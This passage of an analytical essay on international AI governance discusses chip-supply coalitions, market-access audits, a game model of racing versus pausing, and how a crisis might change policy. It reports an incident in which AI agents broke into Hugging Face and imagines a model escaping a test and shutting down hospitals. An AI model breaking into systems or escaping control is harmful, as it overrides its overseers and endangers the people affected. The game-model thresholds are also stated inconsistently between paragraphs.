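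The greatest strength of a coalition that included the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and South Korea would be its control over the chip supply. It could stop exporting equipment, materials and memory that chipmakers in the United States and Taiwan need. But it could not switch off the chips already in American and Chinese data centres, and China is building its own supply chain. The coalition would probably need years to seriously damage AI development, and Washington could retaliate with tariffs or threaten to withdraw military protection from Japan, South Korea and much of Europe.

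PYMNTS summarises a more modest plan for the same countries by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr. Countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the European Union would open their combined market only to AI companies that accept independent audits and testing before release. They would agree on a common agenda, including limits for frontier AI, before a summit in Geneva in June 2027. Aguirre likewise wants every country to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements, and to halt the development of AI that improves itself.

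Offering companies access to a market is more likely to persuade them to accept audits than to stop developing AI. Suppose a company earns 25% of its revenue in the coalition's countries. It will accept audits that cost 2% of its revenue to keep those customers, but if a ban would cost it 60% of its future revenue, it will lose less by leaving. A coalition that wanted a ban would therefore have to threaten companies with more than the loss of its market, which is why the stricter proposal relies on embargoes.

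Middle powers would also have to give up some ambitions. The seven European governments are considering giving their laboratory enough computing time each year to train a single model at about 140 times MIRI's cap. They could still use the laboratory for smaller scientific systems, but not to catch up with the frontier.

### What a crisis could change

A disaster could make a ban acceptable to governments that now oppose it. In the game model by Roussel and colleagues, two equal states in a winner-takes-all race both race if they put *C*, the cost of a catastrophe, below about 1.6, and both pause if they put it above about 8.9. If an accident raised both governments' estimates from 1 to 5, they would no longer be certain to race, but each would still have to trust the other to pause. That trust would be much more likely if they already had working inspections.

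A crisis could also make AI look more valuable. If AI proved decisive in a war, that would raise *W*, the winner's advantage in the model. Two equal states that put *C* at 7 would both pause at *W* = 0.7, because 7 is above the upper threshold of 5.9. At *W* = 1 they would be back in the range where they need to trust each other. A government that saw AI as decisive would probably want more computing power quickly, and allies to help pay for it. This would help Intelsat for AGI if the government had time to negotiate with eight others. In an emergency, it might take over its own AI companies instead.

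The incidents of 2026 were a small test of what governments would accept. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, world leaders called for control of AI, and the United States and China agreed on their incident channel. But Trump refused to slow down, and Bessent blamed Chinese models for AI attacks and concluded that American laboratories had to stay at the frontier. People who already wanted a ban took the incidents as proof that the companies had lost control of their products.

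How governments interpret an AI incident could matter most in the first hours. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Suppose an American model escaped from a test and shut down Chinese hospitals. If Washington quickly explained what had happened and let Chinese experts check the evidence, the accident could become an argument for common limits. If Washington stayed silent, Beijing would have a reason to retaliate and to speed up its own programme.

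Governments could order a temporary halt within a day, as the US government's order to Anthropic in June suggests. Setting up inspections or agreeing on how nine countries would share control of a project would take longer. The design with a finished text, trained inspectors and some willing countries would have an advantage after a crisis, but neither has all three.
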